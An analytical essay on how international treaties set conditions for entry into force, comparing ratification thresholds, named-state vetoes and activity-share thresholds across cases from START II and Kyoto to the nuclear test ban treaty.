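### Where security treaties depart from the game

The Chemical Weapons Convention contradicts part of the theory. In the game, once the required 65 states had joined, the 66th should have stayed out and benefited from the others' restraint, but 22 more states joined by the day the convention entered into force. Only parties could have council seats and inspector posts, which gave states a reason to join. When membership itself is valuable, a threshold matters less for preventing free riding and more for protecting states from being bound too early.

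Gerber and colleagues acknowledge that they studied small groups of identical players with perfect enforcement, but they expect the basic findings to hold in more complex settings. That expectation is doubtful for security treaties.

States differ greatly in how much their restraint benefits others. The ten-state game can be modified so that restraint by each of two major powers gives every state 3.5, while restraint by each of the other eight gives every state 0.375. Restraint by all ten still brings each a net gain of 6. But a treaty with a threshold of eight could enter into force among the eight smaller states alone, and each of them would lose 1. A threshold based on the number of ratifications therefore protects early ratifiers only if restraint by each of the states counted is worth roughly the same to the others.

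In the models, every state that joins also complies. A real party can ratify and then cheat in secret, and in a ten-member treaty a state that does so gains 9 instead of 6. The threshold doesn't help, because a state is pivotal only before entry into force. Under Article 55 of the Vienna Convention, a treaty does not end merely because its membership falls below the number needed for entry into force, unless the treaty provides otherwise. A state that cheats undetected also remains a member. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, argues for this reason that a climate treaty has to enforce compliance as well as participation. Enforcement may be difficult. Dannenberg and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which members could break their commitments and pay for an outside enforcer. Average contributions fell, contrary to the theory.

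Finally, an outsider in the game does no harm beyond withholding its own contribution of 1. A state outside a weapons treaty may be able to do what the treaty is meant to prevent, or to threaten neighbours that have disarmed. If one unrestrained state can destroy the whole benefit, the nine states that restrain themselves each give up 4 and gain nothing. That state cannot free ride, because staying out spoils the result for itself as well, but every member has good reason to insist that it join. If the outsider instead gains power over the states that have bound themselves, it has more reason to refuse than any free rider in the laboratory had, and being pivotal may not be enough to bring it in.

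## What happens when particular states must ratify?

If one state could undermine a treaty by staying out, the drafters can require that state to ratify before the treaty enters into force, but this also gives the state a veto. The table orders nine treaties by the number of states that could each block entry into force.

| Treaty | States with a veto | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | None alone | In force after 9 months |
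| START II | 2 | Never in force |
| Limited Test Ban Treaty | 3 | In force after 2 months |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | 3 | In force after 20 months |
| Biological Weapons Convention | 3 | In force after 36 months |
| Open Skies Treaty | 11, counting Russia and Belarus separately | In force after 117 months |
| Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe | 22 | In force within 2 years |
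| Adapted version of the same treaty | 30 | Never in force |
| Treaty of Tlatelolco | Every state in the region and several outside it, but each member could waive this | In force after 14 months for two states and after nearly 36 years for all |

### Two states

Every treaty between two states is a named-state treaty, since both must ratify it. START II, which Presidents Bush and Yeltsin signed in January 1993, would have cut American and Russian strategic warheads to between 3,000 and 3,500 on each side and banned land-based missiles with more than one warhead. The US Senate approved it in 1996 by 87 votes to 4.

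The Russian parliament did not approve START II until April 2000, and it attached conditions. Russia would not exchange instruments of ratification until the United States had also ratified several agreements from 1997, including some that clarified which missile defences the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 allowed. President Clinton never sent those agreements to the Senate, where they had little chance of approval. The United States left the 1972 treaty in June 2002, and Russia abandoned START II the next day.

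START II failed even though both legislatures had approved it. The Russian parliament kept the conditions on its approval, whereas the US Senate had voted down similar conditions for the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997. The seven-year delay after signature had also allowed US-Russian relations to worsen. By 2000, NATO had admitted three former Soviet allies and bombed Yugoslavia.

### Three powers

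The Limited Test Ban Treaty needed ratification only by the United States, the Soviet Union and the United Kingdom, which had written it. According to the U.S. Department of State's *Treaty Banning Nuclear Weapon Tests in the Atmosphere*, their negotiators met in Moscow on 15 July 1963 and had a text within ten days. The U.S. Senate approved it by 80 votes to 19 in September. All three governments deposited their instruments of ratification on 10 October, and the treaty entered into force that day.

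This speed is a little misleading, because governments had been trying to agree on a test ban for eight years. They disagreed mainly over how to check for secret underground tests. The Soviet Union would accept no more than three inspections a year on its territory, and the United States wanted at least seven. In 1963 the three powers left underground tests out of the ban. When the states with a veto write the treaty, they can ratify it quickly, but they leave out anything that one of them would refuse.

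The three powers went ahead without France, which had taken part in the first talks in 1955. France insisted on nuclear disarmament before it would give up testing, and it exploded its first device in February 1960. China tested its first in 1964. Neither has joined the treaty, and France kept testing in the atmosphere until 1974 and China until 1980.

The three original parties could also veto amendments after the treaty entered into force. In 1988 six countries proposed extending the ban to underground tests. A conference considered the proposal in January 1991, but the United States had already made clear that it would block it.

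The Non-Proliferation Treaty required ratification by the same three powers and forty other signatories. Its entry clause identifies the three as the treaty's depositaries. The same paragraph, as printed in East Germany's law gazette (Gesetzblatt der DDR, 1969), defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. France and China also met that definition, so five states had nuclear-weapon status, but only three could block the treaty's entry into force. Koplow (2017), in *Sherlock Holmes Meets Rube Goldberg*, explains that neither France nor China was likely to join soon, and that the negotiators weren't inclined to wait for them.

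China joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in March 1992 and France that August, 22 years after it entered into force. Until they joined, the treaty did not oblige them to negotiate on disarmament or to refrain from helping other states get nuclear weapons. France had declared in 1968 that it would behave as if it were a party. China's absence probably did more harm. China reportedly gave Pakistan a bomb design and highly enriched uranium in the early 1980s, which it has denied. Membership might not have prevented such a transfer, but the transfer would have breached the treaty.

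Waiting for France and China would almost certainly have done even more harm. If the clause had required all five nuclear-weapon states to ratify, the treaty could not have entered into force before August 1992, unless having a veto had led France and China to join sooner. That seems unlikely, since China openly denounced the treaty and could have used a veto to stop it. By Koplow's dates, Belgium, West Germany, the Netherlands, Japan and Switzerland all joined between 1975 and 1977. These industrial countries could plausibly have built nuclear weapons, and they made a binding promise not to do so at least fifteen years earlier than they could have under a five-power rule.

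The Biological Weapons Convention required 22 ratifications, including those of the same three depositaries. The ratification dates in the United Nations' *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological* show that the Philippines deposited the 22nd instrument on 21 May 1973, when none of the three depositaries had ratified. All three ratified on 26 March 1975, by which time 47 states had done so. By this rough measure, the named-state requirement delayed entry into force by 22 months.

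The depositaries did not oppose the convention. According to Tuzmukhamedov's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological*, the United States and the Soviet Union introduced identical drafts on 5 August 1971. The UN General Assembly approved the text by 110 votes to none. But in the US Senate, the convention became tied to the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which bans the use of chemical and biological weapons in war. Senators disagreed with the administration about whether the protocol covered tear gas and the herbicides that American forces had sprayed in Vietnam. They approved both treaties in December 1974, after President Ford offered a compromise.

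Having the United States and the Soviet Union as parties from the start was arguably worth a delay of under two years. But their participation did not ensure compliance. The convention has no verification system, and the Soviet Union went on to run a large secret biological weapons programme, which Yeltsin acknowledged in 1992.

Tuzmukhamedov explains that having three depositaries also served a purpose unrelated to the veto, which was to help states join even if other governments did not recognise them. East Germany, for example, deposited its instrument only in Moscow, and the Republic of China (the government on Taiwan) only in Washington.

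### Any three of five

The IAEA Statute, which set up the agency that inspects civilian nuclear plants, had a less strict rule. It needed 18 states to ratify, including at least three of Canada, France, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and the United States. It opened for signature in October 1956 and entered into force in July 1957.

Blocking the statute would have taken refusals by three of the five listed states, so no state could block it alone. If each state had an independent 95% chance of ratifying, there would be a 99.9% chance that at least three of the five ratified, compared with an 86% chance if three particular states all had to ratify.

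Those odds are too optimistic, since allies tend to act together. Four of the five were NATO members. They could have started the agency without the Soviet Union, and any three of them could have blocked it by refusing to ratify. The Soviet Union could do neither alone. This kind of rule suits a treaty that can work even if one of the listed powers stays out. It would be much riskier for a weapons treaty between two rivals, because it could bind one of them and leave the other free.

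### Eleven states and thirty

The Open Skies Treaty of 1992 allows its parties to fly unarmed observation aircraft over each other's territory. To enter into force, it needed 20 ratifications, including those of its two depositaries, Canada and Hungary, and of every state that had agreed to accept at least eight flights a year. This gave a veto to the United States, Germany, France, the United Kingdom, Italy, Turkey, Ukraine, and Russia and Belarus, which shared a quota. Hungary had agreed to accept fewer than eight flights, so it had a veto only because it was a depositary.

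The quota rule makes sense for this treaty. Its main benefit to NATO was the chance to fly over the former Soviet Union, so there was little point in starting without Russia. But Ukraine did not ratify until 2000, and Russia and Belarus deposited their instruments only on 2 November 2001. The treaty entered into force sixty days later, on 1 January 2002. The United States had been ready since 1993. (In the meantime the signatories applied parts of the treaty provisionally.)

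The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe limited the tanks, artillery, aircraft and other heavy weapons that NATO and the Soviet bloc could keep on the continent. All 22 states listed in its preamble had to ratify it, as Koplow notes. It still entered into force within two years of its signing in November 1990, even though the Soviet Union broke up during that time. Ratification was most likely quick because nearly every government wanted to secure the cuts before the political situation changed again.

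The Soviet bloc soon dissolved, so limits for each bloc made little sense. In November 1999 the treaty's 30 parties signed an adapted version with a limit for each country, and again every party had to ratify. At the same summit in Istanbul, Russia promised to withdraw its forces from Moldova and to close bases in Georgia. The NATO states refused to ratify until Russia had kept these promises.

Russia had left most of its Georgian bases by late 2007, but it kept troops in Moldova. Belarus, Kazakhstan, Russia and Ukraine approved the adapted treaty, but no NATO member did. This left Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, which joined NATO in 2004, outside any limits, because the old treaty had no way to admit them. Russia complained about this repeatedly, stopped observing the 1990 treaty in December 2007, and formally left it in November 2023.

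NATO governments could reasonably say that a limit on Russian forces meant little while Russian troops stayed in Moldova without Moldova's consent. Their refusal to ratify may also have sped up Russia's withdrawal from Georgia. But it kept the adapted treaty from entering into force for all 30 states and left in place the old one, whose limits Russia increasingly resented.

### Why some vetoes did little harm

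If each named state again has a 95% chance of ratifying, independently of the others, the chance that all of them ratify is 57% for eleven states and only 21% for thirty. But the outcome doesn't depend only on the number of states. The original treaty on conventional forces in Europe entered into force even though any of 22 states could have blocked it, whereas START II needed only two ratifications and never did.

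Vetoes over entry into force did the least harm when the states holding them had written the treaty and still wanted it at ratification. The powers named in the Partial Test Ban Treaty and the Outer Space Treaty ratified quickly because they wanted the treaties, not because the treaties named them. The CTBT requires ratification by 44 listed states, including some that opposed it.

A government that wants a treaty must also get its legislature to approve it, and the legislature usually had no part in the negotiations. The US Senate took seven weeks to approve the test ban, but Russia's parliament took more than nine years to approve the Open Skies treaty. The longer approval takes, the more likely it is that the government will change or a new dispute will arise first.

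Several of the worst delays came from disputes over issues outside the treaty's terms. Senators held up the ban on biological weapons over tear gas and herbicides, Russia's parliament tied START II to missile defence, and NATO tied the limits on conventional forces to Russian bases. Koplow thinks such bargaining can also help, because a state can promise to ratify as soon as a rival does, and a few such deals can draw in others. When a treaty requires only a set number of ratifications, a failed bargain usually keeps out only the states involved, but it blocks the treaty for everyone when those states are required by name.

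### The Treaty of Tlatelolco

The Treaty of Tlatelolco of 1967, which bans nuclear weapons from Latin America, combined very strict conditions with a way around them. Article 28, in the University of Minnesota Human Rights Library's *Treaty for the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons in Latin America* (1967), sets four conditions for entry into force across the region:

1. Every eligible state that existed in the region when the treaty opened for signature must ratify it.
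2. Every outside state that is responsible for territory in the zone must ratify a protocol applying the ban there.
3. Every state with nuclear weapons must ratify another protocol, promising to respect the ban and not to use or threaten to use nuclear weapons against the parties.
4. The parties must conclude agreements with the IAEA on inspecting their nuclear activities.

On their own, these conditions would have given a veto to Cuba, to the remaining colonial powers and to every nuclear-armed state. But the treaty's next paragraph lets each signatory waive any or all of them for itself, without anyone else's consent, by attaching a declaration to its instrument of ratification when it deposits the instrument or later. The treaty binds a ratifying state once the conditions it has not waived are met, or immediately if it has waived all four.

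The same article required Mexico, the depositary, to call a meeting to set up the treaty's agency once the treaty was in force for eleven states. This explains why sources give two starting dates. The University of Minnesota Human Rights Library gives 22 April 1968, when El Salvador became the second state, after Mexico, to ratify with a waiver. NTI's *Tlatelolco Treaty* gives 25 April 1969, when the treaty took effect for the eleventh state.

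The two protocols were not delayed either, because each took effect for an outside power as soon as that power ratified it. The United Kingdom promised in December 1969 not to use nuclear weapons against the parties, and the United States made the same promise in May 1971.

States still had some reason to want the full conditions met. Until then the ban covered only the territory of the states that had joined, but afterwards it would also cover large areas of the Atlantic and Pacific. A state could also revoke its waiver with effect from the day it gave notice, whereas withdrawing from the treaty itself took three months.

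Koplow describes the waiver as a compromise between Brazil and Mexico, which disagreed about how strict the conditions should be. Within eight years the treaty was in force for about three quarters of the eligible states, and *Latin America Nuclear Free Zone Treaty (1967)* counts 23 such states at the start of 1989. Argentina had signed but not ratified. Brazil and Chile had ratified without a waiver, so the treaty did not yet bind them. All three joined fully in 1994. Cuba was the last to ratify, on 23 October 2002, and without the waiver the treaty would not have been in force for any state until then.

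The early members took a risk by waiving the full conditions. For a quarter of a century, Mexico and its partners had given up nuclear weapons while Argentina and Brazil, which had the most advanced nuclear programmes in the region, had not. Most of the early members had no plans to build a bomb, so they gave up little by making the promise, even if their neighbours did not make it. A state that faces an armed rival would find a waiver much less attractive, and might sensibly insist on waiting until the full conditions are met.

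The waiver probably did little to change policy in Argentina and Brazil. They joined after civilian governments had replaced military rule and agreed, in 1991, to inspect each other's nuclear plants. But once they had decided to join, the waiver let them do so in 1994 instead of waiting eight more years for Cuba to ratify.

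## Can a share of the regulated activity replace a list of states?

Instead of naming the states that matter most, drafters can require that the ratifying states together account for a given share of the activity the treaty regulates, such as emissions or shipping tonnage. This prevents many small states from bringing the treaty into force by themselves. Treaties with such a threshold usually also set a minimum number of states, so that a few large ones can't bring it into force alone.

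A clause of this kind can still give one state a veto. If the treaty requires a share *T* of the activity, a state with more than 1 − *T* can block it alone, because all the others together have less than *T*. With a threshold of 55%, a state can block the treaty alone only if it has more than 45% of the activity.

| Treaty | States | Share required | Share that blocks alone | From adoption to entry into force |
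|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol (ozone layer) | 11 | Two thirds of world consumption | Over 33% | 15 months |
| Kyoto Protocol (climate) | 55 | 55% of industrialised countries' carbon dioxide | Over 45% | 7 years |
| Paris Agreement (climate) | 55 | 55% of world emissions | Over 45% | 11 months |
| Ballast Water Convention | 30 | 35% of world shipping tonnage | Over 65% | 13 years |
| Hong Kong Convention (ship recycling) | 15 | 40% of world shipping tonnage, plus recycling capacity | Over 60% of tonnage | 16 years |

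The two conventions that asked for the smallest shares took the longest.

### Kyoto and the percentage

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set emission limits for industrialised countries. According to the United Nations depositary page, it needed 55 ratifications to enter into force, including from industrialised countries that together had produced at least 55% of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. In the official table published by the UN climate convention (UNFCCC), the United States had 36.1% of those emissions, Russia 17.4%, Japan 8.5% and Germany 7.4%.

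The negotiators knew that the percentage would decide who held a veto. Iran and some other states wanted to require every industrialised country to ratify, which would have amounted to a list. Japan and Canada called for 75%, while the developing countries wanted no more than 50%. Raúl Estrada, who chaired the talks, had a footnote added to the draft warning ministers that 75% would let one country block the protocol, without naming the country. He eventually chose 55%. In the final session Canada still asked for 65% and Japan for 60%, but Estrada ruled that there was no consensus for a change.

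The official table shows how much depended on those few points.

| Threshold | Could block alone at the start | Could block alone once the United States had refused |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | Nobody | Russia |
| 55% | Nobody | Russia |
| 60% | Nobody | Russia, Japan, Germany, the UK |
| 65% or 75% | The United States | Already blocked |

In 2001 the United States announced that it would not ratify the Kyoto Protocol. Under Canada's higher threshold, this would have prevented the protocol from entering into force. Under the 55% threshold, the other countries still had 63.9% of the emissions, 8.9 points more than they needed. Japan's share was slightly too small to block entry into force alone, but Japan and Australia, which had 2.1%, could have blocked it together. Russia could have blocked it alone, because the remaining countries had only 46.5% without it. By March 2003, according to *Political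 History of the Kyoto Protocol* (2003), 105 countries had ratified, almost twice the number required, but they accounted for 43.9% of the emissions.

Nobody had named Russia in the protocol. It became indispensable because another state refused, which can't happen under a fixed list.

### What Russia asked for

Ratifying the Kyoto Protocol required little of Russia. Its limit for 2008 to 2012 was 100% of its 1990 emissions, according to the UNFCCC's list of targets, and its industry had collapsed after 1990. Oliphant (2012) reported in the Moscow Times that Russia emitted 2.16 billion tonnes in 2009, 35.6% less than in 1990. That was roughly 1.2 billion tonnes below its limit, and the protocol let countries sell unused allowances.

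*Russia and the post-2012 climate regime* (Korppoo, 2008) notes that Russia nonetheless made further demands in return for ratifying. Russia obtained one concession within the climate talks, in November 2001, when the other governments nearly doubled the credit it could claim for carbon absorbed by its managed forests, from 17.6 to 33 million tonnes a year.

The larger bargain concerned trade. Russia wanted to join the World Trade Organization (WTO) and needed the European Union's agreement. The EU objected to Russia's low domestic gas prices, which it regarded as a subsidy to Russian industry. In April 2004, Carnegie Endowment (2004) described the protocol as valuable leverage for Russia in these talks and proposed a compromise in which Russia would raise domestic gas prices by about 20% a year for five or six years, to two and a half to three times their original level.

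The EU and Russia settled on 21 May 2004. Russia only had to double the price by 2010, according to India Environment Portal's *Conditional support*. That day Putin said the EU's concessions "cannot but have a positive effect" on Russia's attitude to the protocol. He promised to speed up ratification, though Space Daily reported that he would not set a date. The lower house of parliament approved the protocol that October by 334 votes to 73, and the upper house by 139 to 1 (RFE/RL). The protocol entered into force on 16 February 2005.

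An analyst at a Moscow bank said at the time that this was clearly a trade, and Putin came close to saying so himself. Henry and Sundstrom (2007), in *Russia and the Kyoto protocol*, also find that he delayed partly to win concessions in other negotiations, but they add that he wanted clearer evidence of what Russia stood to gain or lose, and that he wanted Russia to look like a good member of the club of advanced industrial states. His own economic adviser was warning that the protocol would stifle growth, so some of the hesitation may have been real. The veto probably got Russia easier terms on gas, but it didn't get Russia into the WTO, which it joined only in August 2012. By the end of that year Russia had refused to take on limits for a second Kyoto period.

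The other governments thus made concessions to secure ratification by a state that did not have to cut its emissions. In return, the protocol entered into force without the United States, the largest emitter in the group. A clause requiring U.S. ratification would have prevented this.

### Why Paris was faster

The Paris Agreement of December 2015 kept both of Kyoto's thresholds but counted global greenhouse gas emissions, so no state had close to the 45% share it would have needed to block the agreement alone.

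China and the United States deposited their instruments together on 3 September 2016. They produced about 38% of world emissions, according to WRI's *US and China Join Paris Agreement*. Inside Climate News' *U.S. and China Ratify Paris Agreement, Upping Pressure on Other Nations* put the share of the 24 other parties that had joined by then at only about 1%, although they made up nearly half of the required number of states. The EU deposited its instrument on 5 October. With several other ratifications, this raised the share of emissions covered to 56.87%, according to a Reuters report in The Express Tribune, and the agreement entered into force on 4 November.

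The Paris Agreement's clause was easier to satisfy than Kyoto's. If China and the United States had both refused to ratify, the other parties would still have accounted for about 62% of emissions, enough for the agreement to enter into force unless a party with more than about 7% also refused. In practice, though, a clause that required ratification by China, the United States and the EU by name would have been satisfied on the same day in October.

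The Paris Agreement took effect quickly mainly because governments were willing to join, and they had much less to fear from it than from Kyoto. Kyoto would have required the United States to cut its emissions to 7% below the 1990 level, and Japan to 6% below. Under the Paris Agreement, each state writes its own plan and submits a more ambitious one every five years, as Resilience's *US, China Formally Join Paris Climate Agreement* explains. President Obama joined without asking the Senate, which he could hardly have done with a binding target like Kyoto's. Governments also had reason to hurry because Donald Trump, who opposed the agreement, was running for president that November.

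Kyoto would probably have entered into force sooner if its threshold had been a share of world emissions. Developing countries had no targets under it, so they could have supplied much of the missing share without having to limit their own emissions, and Russia would have had less bargaining power. But a share supplied by states that the treaty doesn't restrict is a poor measure of how much of the activity it will control.

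### A threshold backed by trade limits

The Montreal Protocol of September 1987 restricts chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. It required the largest share of the regulated activity among the five treaties and still entered into force on the first day it could. Under the clause in UNEP's *Article 16*, it would start on 1 January 1989 if at least eleven states or regional organisations had ratified it, they accounted for two thirds of estimated world consumption of the chemicals in 1986, and the parent convention on the ozone layer had met its own condition. Otherwise, it would start ninety days after all these conditions were met. They were met in time for the January date, according to a note in the copy of the treaty at Qanoon, an Omani legal database.

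The protocol also used trade limits to penalize states that stayed out. Within a year of entry into force, each party had to ban imports of the controlled chemicals from states outside the protocol, with limits on exports and on products containing the chemicals to follow. The threshold made these limits effective, because once members accounted for two thirds of world consumption, a producer in an outside state stood to lose most of its possible customers. If eleven small states had started the protocol alone, the same ban would mainly have cut off their own supplies.

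This pairing is the best answer to free riding in the historical record. It is hard to say how much of the speed it explains, because only a few companies made most of these chemicals, which made limiting them far easier than limiting carbon dioxide.

### Ships and their flags

The shipping conventions count a merchant ship toward the state whose flag it flies. Owners can choose the flag, and many register their ships in Panama, Liberia or the Marshall Islands although they live and do business elsewhere. Small countries with large registries therefore make up a large part of the count.

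The Ballast Water Convention of 2004 requires ships to treat the water they carry for stability, which can spread invasive species from one sea to another. To enter into force, it needed 30 states with 35% of world tonnage. No single registry was large enough to block this, but several of the largest stayed out at the same time. At one stage 44 states had joined, with 32.89% of tonnage, according to IMO, the UN's shipping agency. Finland's accession on 8 September 2016 brought the total to 52 parties with 35.1441% (IMO, 2016), and the convention entered into force a year later.

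Larger registries then joined quickly. *Ballast Water Management Treaty Ratifications Boost* (Lakshmi, 2017) reports that by June 2017 the convention had 59 parties with 65.18% of tonnage. Seven new parties, including the Bahamas and Singapore, had added 30 percentage points in nine months. The most likely reason is that parties must apply the rules to any ship that calls at their ports, whatever its flag. Before entry into force, a registry that stayed out helped its shipowners avoid the cost of new equipment, but most of those ships would have to comply afterwards anyway.

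The Hong Kong Convention of 2009, on the safe scrapping of ships, added a third condition, on recycling capacity. According to IMO's *Recycling of ships and the Hong Kong Convention*, at least 15 states had to join, with 40% of world tonnage and with recycling capacity equal to at least 3% of their combined fleets. The capacity condition was sensible because the rules would achieve little if the countries that break up ships stayed out. But each large registry that joined also raised the capacity required. Members with 40% of world tonnage needed capacity equal to 1.2% of the world fleet, and members with 57% would have needed 1.7%.

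The convention therefore needed both ship registries and recycling countries, two groups with little connection to each other. Liberia, a registry, and Bangladesh, a recycling country, both joined on 26 June 2023. This brought the total to 22 states with about 45.81% of tonnage, according to Bureau Veritas' *Entry Into force of IMO Hong Kong ship recycling Convention* (2023). The convention entered into force 24 months later, as its terms required.

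### Choices behind the percentage

Using a percentage instead of a list still favours some states, because the drafters have to decide what it measures, and each decision gives some states more weight. The first decision is the base year. Kyoto used 1990 and Montreal 1986, both already past, so no government could enlarge its share afterwards. An old base year can misstate present shares, but a newer one doesn't necessarily remove a veto. Russia's emissions fell by nearly 40% after 1991, according to Dialogue Earth's *Rare Russian CO2 data shows 11% rise since 1999*. If Kyoto's table had included that fall and left every other country's emissions unchanged, Russia's share would have been about 11% instead of 17.4%, and the American share about 39%. All the other countries together would have had 50%, less than the 55% Kyoto required, so Russia would still have had a veto after the United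 States refused to join. Japan, at about 9%, would have gained one too.

A threshold based on a share of the activity also requires figures for each state. Kyoto's table covered only the 34 industrialised countries that had submitted their first national reports by the day the protocol was adopted. Ukraine, a large emitter, had not, so its ratification could not count towards the 55%. The United States had proposed counting world emissions, but developing countries had not yet reported official data. The Paris Agreement used the latest emissions figure that each party had communicated by the date of adoption, according to Article 21 as reproduced on Lewik, a legal reference site. Such figures can come from different years, and each government reports its own.

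Which country an activity counts toward can matter as much as the activity's size. The Montreal Protocol defines consumption as production plus imports minus exports (text published by the British foreign ministry, FCDO 1990), so chemicals that one country made and another bought counted toward the buyer. If the drafters had counted production instead, exporting countries would have had more weight. The same problem arises with shipping tonnage when a ship is registered outside its owner's country, and it would arise with AI computing power when a company runs its data centres abroad.

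Finally, states' shares can change over time. The shipping conventions set no base year, so when owners switch flags or fleets grow, a treaty can move closer to its threshold or further from it even if no state ratifies. With fixed figures, only a new ratification adds to the total. The threshold no longer matters once a treaty is in force. The Paris Agreement, for example, has stayed in force even though the United States left it in 2020 and again in January 2026.

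## Why has the nuclear test ban treaty never entered into force?

The CTBT bans all nuclear explosions, including small ones and those meant for civil engineering. By late 2026, 188 states had signed it and 179 had ratified it, according to *Что такое ДВЗЯИ*, a short guide by the Russian newspaper Kommersant. The treaty binds none of them, because it cannot enter into force until all 44 states listed in its Annex 2 ratify, and only 35 have. It's much less certain that a looser rule would have led the United States and China to ratify.

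### The five paragraphs of Article XIV

Under the first paragraph of Article XIV, the treaty enters into force 180 days after all 44 listed states have ratified it, but no earlier than 24 September 1998 (text in James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, *NPT Briefing Book 2026*, 2026). Only about ten of the 44 had ratified by that date. The treaty has no waiver for this condition, and Article XV bars reservations to the articles and annexes, so a state can't ratify the treaty and exempt itself from the list.

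Under the second paragraph, if the treaty is still not in force three years after opening for signature, a majority of the ratifying states can ask the depositary to convene a conference. The conference examines how far states have met the condition and decides, by consensus, on lawful measures to "accelerate the ratification process". It cannot remove a state from the list or bring the treaty into force before every listed state has ratified.

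Under the third paragraph, this process repeats at later anniversaries until the treaty is in force. The fourth requires that all signatories be invited as observers. China and the United States can therefore attend, but India, North Korea and Pakistan have no right to an invitation because they have never signed. Under the fifth, the treaty would bind states that ratify or accede after its entry into force from the thirtieth day after they deposit their instruments.

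### How the list came to have 44 names

Annex 2 gives a rule for choosing the states and then lists them by name. A state had to be a member of the Conference on Disarmament on 18 June 1996 and to have formally taken part in that year's session. It also had to appear in either the IAEA's April 1996 list of countries with nuclear power reactors or its December 1995 list of countries with research reactors.

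These dates and editions are fixed, so the list stays the same when countries build or close reactors. The United Arab Emirates has since started up four power reactors but is not on it. The list still includes Zaire, which was renamed the Democratic Republic of the Congo in 1997. The treaty has an amendment procedure, but states can't use it until the treaty is in force.

The negotiators used reactors as a rough sign that a country might be able to build a bomb. Koplow explains that treaties do not usually name individual countries in this sort of condition, so diplomats borrow a list drawn up for another purpose. The list used for the test ban treaty gave Bangladesh, Colombia and Peru the same veto over entry into force as the United States.

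### The bargaining of 1996

Jaap Ramaker, who chaired the test ban talks in 1996, called entry into force the most contentious issue of their final phase. Governments did not want to give up testing while a rival remained free to test. Many delegations therefore wanted the test ban treaty to take effect only once it had been joined by all five states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear powers (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States). Many also insisted that India, Israel and Pakistan join first. These three were outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and diplomats then called them threshold states.

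The test ban negotiators had another reason to set strict conditions for entry into force. In 1996 the Chemical Weapons Convention looked as though it might take effect without the United States or Russia, and they wanted to avoid the same outcome for their treaty.

Delegations proposed lists of between 29 and 93 states that would have to ratify before the treaty took effect. According to Koplow, a core group that included China, Russia, the United Kingdom, Pakistan and Egypt insisted on covering every state that might be of nuclear concern. Pakistan was most likely thinking of India, and Egypt of Israel. Of these five states, only the United Kingdom's ratification still stands. China, Egypt and Pakistan never ratified, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023.

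The United States tried to soften the condition. One idea was to require ratification by 95% of the listed states, which for a list of 44 would have meant 42. Under another, described in *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* (Carlson, 2019), all states with reactors would have had to ratify, but once the five recognised nuclear powers had done so, a majority of the ratifying states could have called a conference to decide whether to waive the requirement for the rest. Britain did not support a waiver.

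Many delegations were also interested in letting each state waive the condition for itself, much as the Treaty of Tlatelolco does, but this failed too. The United States gave way because it feared there would otherwise be no treaty, and it hoped political pressure would eventually bring in the missing states. Most negotiators expected a delay of no more than a few years.

India objected to the entry-into-force clause throughout. It did not want to be named as a precondition, which would have marked it as a problem state. It also considered the clause coercive, because every government waiting for the treaty to take effect would have a reason to pressure India to join. The negotiators used tables of countries with nuclear reactors to define which states had to ratify, which kept India's name out of the rule itself, but the annex still listed it.

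IPPNW's *30 years later* (2026) recounts that the talks in the Conference on Disarmament, which works by consensus, ended in August 1996 without agreement. The treaty's supporters took the text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it on 10 September by 158 votes to 3. India voted against it, and under Article XIV the treaty still could not enter into force until India ratified it.

### Did the treaty need all 44?

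Carlson, a former head of Australia's nuclear safeguards office, argues that requiring most of the 44 listed states to ratify adds very little. Thirty-five of them belong to the Non-Proliferation Treaty as states without nuclear weapons, and that treaty already forbids them to possess such weapons, and so to test them. The other nine, which matter most to a test ban, are the five recognised nuclear powers, India, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan.

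North Korea complicates this argument. It was still a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1996, so a negotiator applying Carlson's reasoning then could have left it off the list. It announced its withdrawal in 2003 and has conducted six nuclear tests since 2006. But leaving it off would not have exempted it from the ban, since any state can ratify, listed or not. Including it only gave it a veto over the treaty's entry into force, which did not stop the tests.

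The case for the clause is much stronger for the nuclear powers and the threshold states. China could reasonably refuse to give up testing permanently while the United States or India might continue, and Pakistan could say the same about India. The clause protects the first of these states to ratify, because the treaty doesn't take effect until all of them have. Without that protection, some might have refused to sign.

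The treaty also protects its parties by letting them withdraw. Under Article IX, a party can leave on six months' notice if extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests, and a rival's nuclear test would almost certainly qualify. A government that ratified early under a looser entry-into-force clause could therefore have left if a rival tested openly. The right to withdraw would have helped less against secret tests, and leaving a treaty is politically harder than never joining it.

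A list of eight or nine states would have served this purpose better than a list of 44. But it would have singled out India, Israel and Pakistan, which India opposed. It would also have given the nuclear-armed states a special status, and some delegations did not want to reward them for building the bomb. The reactor rule avoided both problems by adding several dozen states whose ratification mattered much less.

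### From the Senate vote to the loss of Russia

The United States was the first country to sign the treaty, but the Senate rejected it by 51 votes to 48 on 13 October 1999. Approval required a two-thirds majority. Opponents doubted that the country could keep its arsenal reliable without testing and that monitoring would catch small secret explosions. President Obama later promised a new attempt, but his officials concluded they did not have the votes. In 2018 the first Trump administration announced that it would not seek ratification.

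The Senate vote did not stop other countries from ratifying. The ratification dates in *Draft Final Declaration and Measures to Promote the Entry into Force* (2025), from the Conference on Facilitating the Entry into Force of the CTBT, show that 26 of the 44 required countries had ratified before the vote and ten more ratified after it. Russia did so in June 2000. Indonesia was the last of the ten, in February 2012, which left eight countries that had not ratified.

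The number rose to nine on 3 November 2023, when Russia withdrew its instrument of ratification. Moscow wanted the same status as the United States, which had signed but not ratified, according to Kommersant's *Договор, не испытанный временем* (2026). Russia remains a signatory, and it said at the time that it would not test unless the United States did. (Some accounts still give 36 ratifications among the 44 because they count Russia's.)

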